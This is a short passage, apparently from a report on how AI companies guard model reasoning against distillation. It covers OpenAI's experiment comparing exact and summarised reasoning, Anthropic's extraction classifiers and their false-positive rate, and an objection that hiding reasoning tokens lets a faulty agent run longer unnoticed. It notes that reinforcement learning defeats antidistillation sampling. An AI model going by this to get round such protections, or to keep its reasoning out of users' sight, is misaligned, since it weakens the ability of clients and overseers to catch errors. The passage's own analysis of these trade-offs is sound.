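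A copier may also find it harder to replace hidden reasoning than to repair altered reasoning. O’Shei reports that OpenAI trained models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some the exact reasoning and others only summaries. The models given the exact reasoning still did better after a small amount of reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning might have closed this gap, so the result is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning defeats antidistillation sampling.

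These measures also affect honest clients, but those clients can usually see what they are losing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that a client can be charged for a blocked request without receiving an answer. At that rate, a business sending a million requests could lose up to 1,000 of them, but it would know which ones and could complain. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because clients pay for those tokens and use them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Without them, a faulty agent may run longer before anyone stops it.
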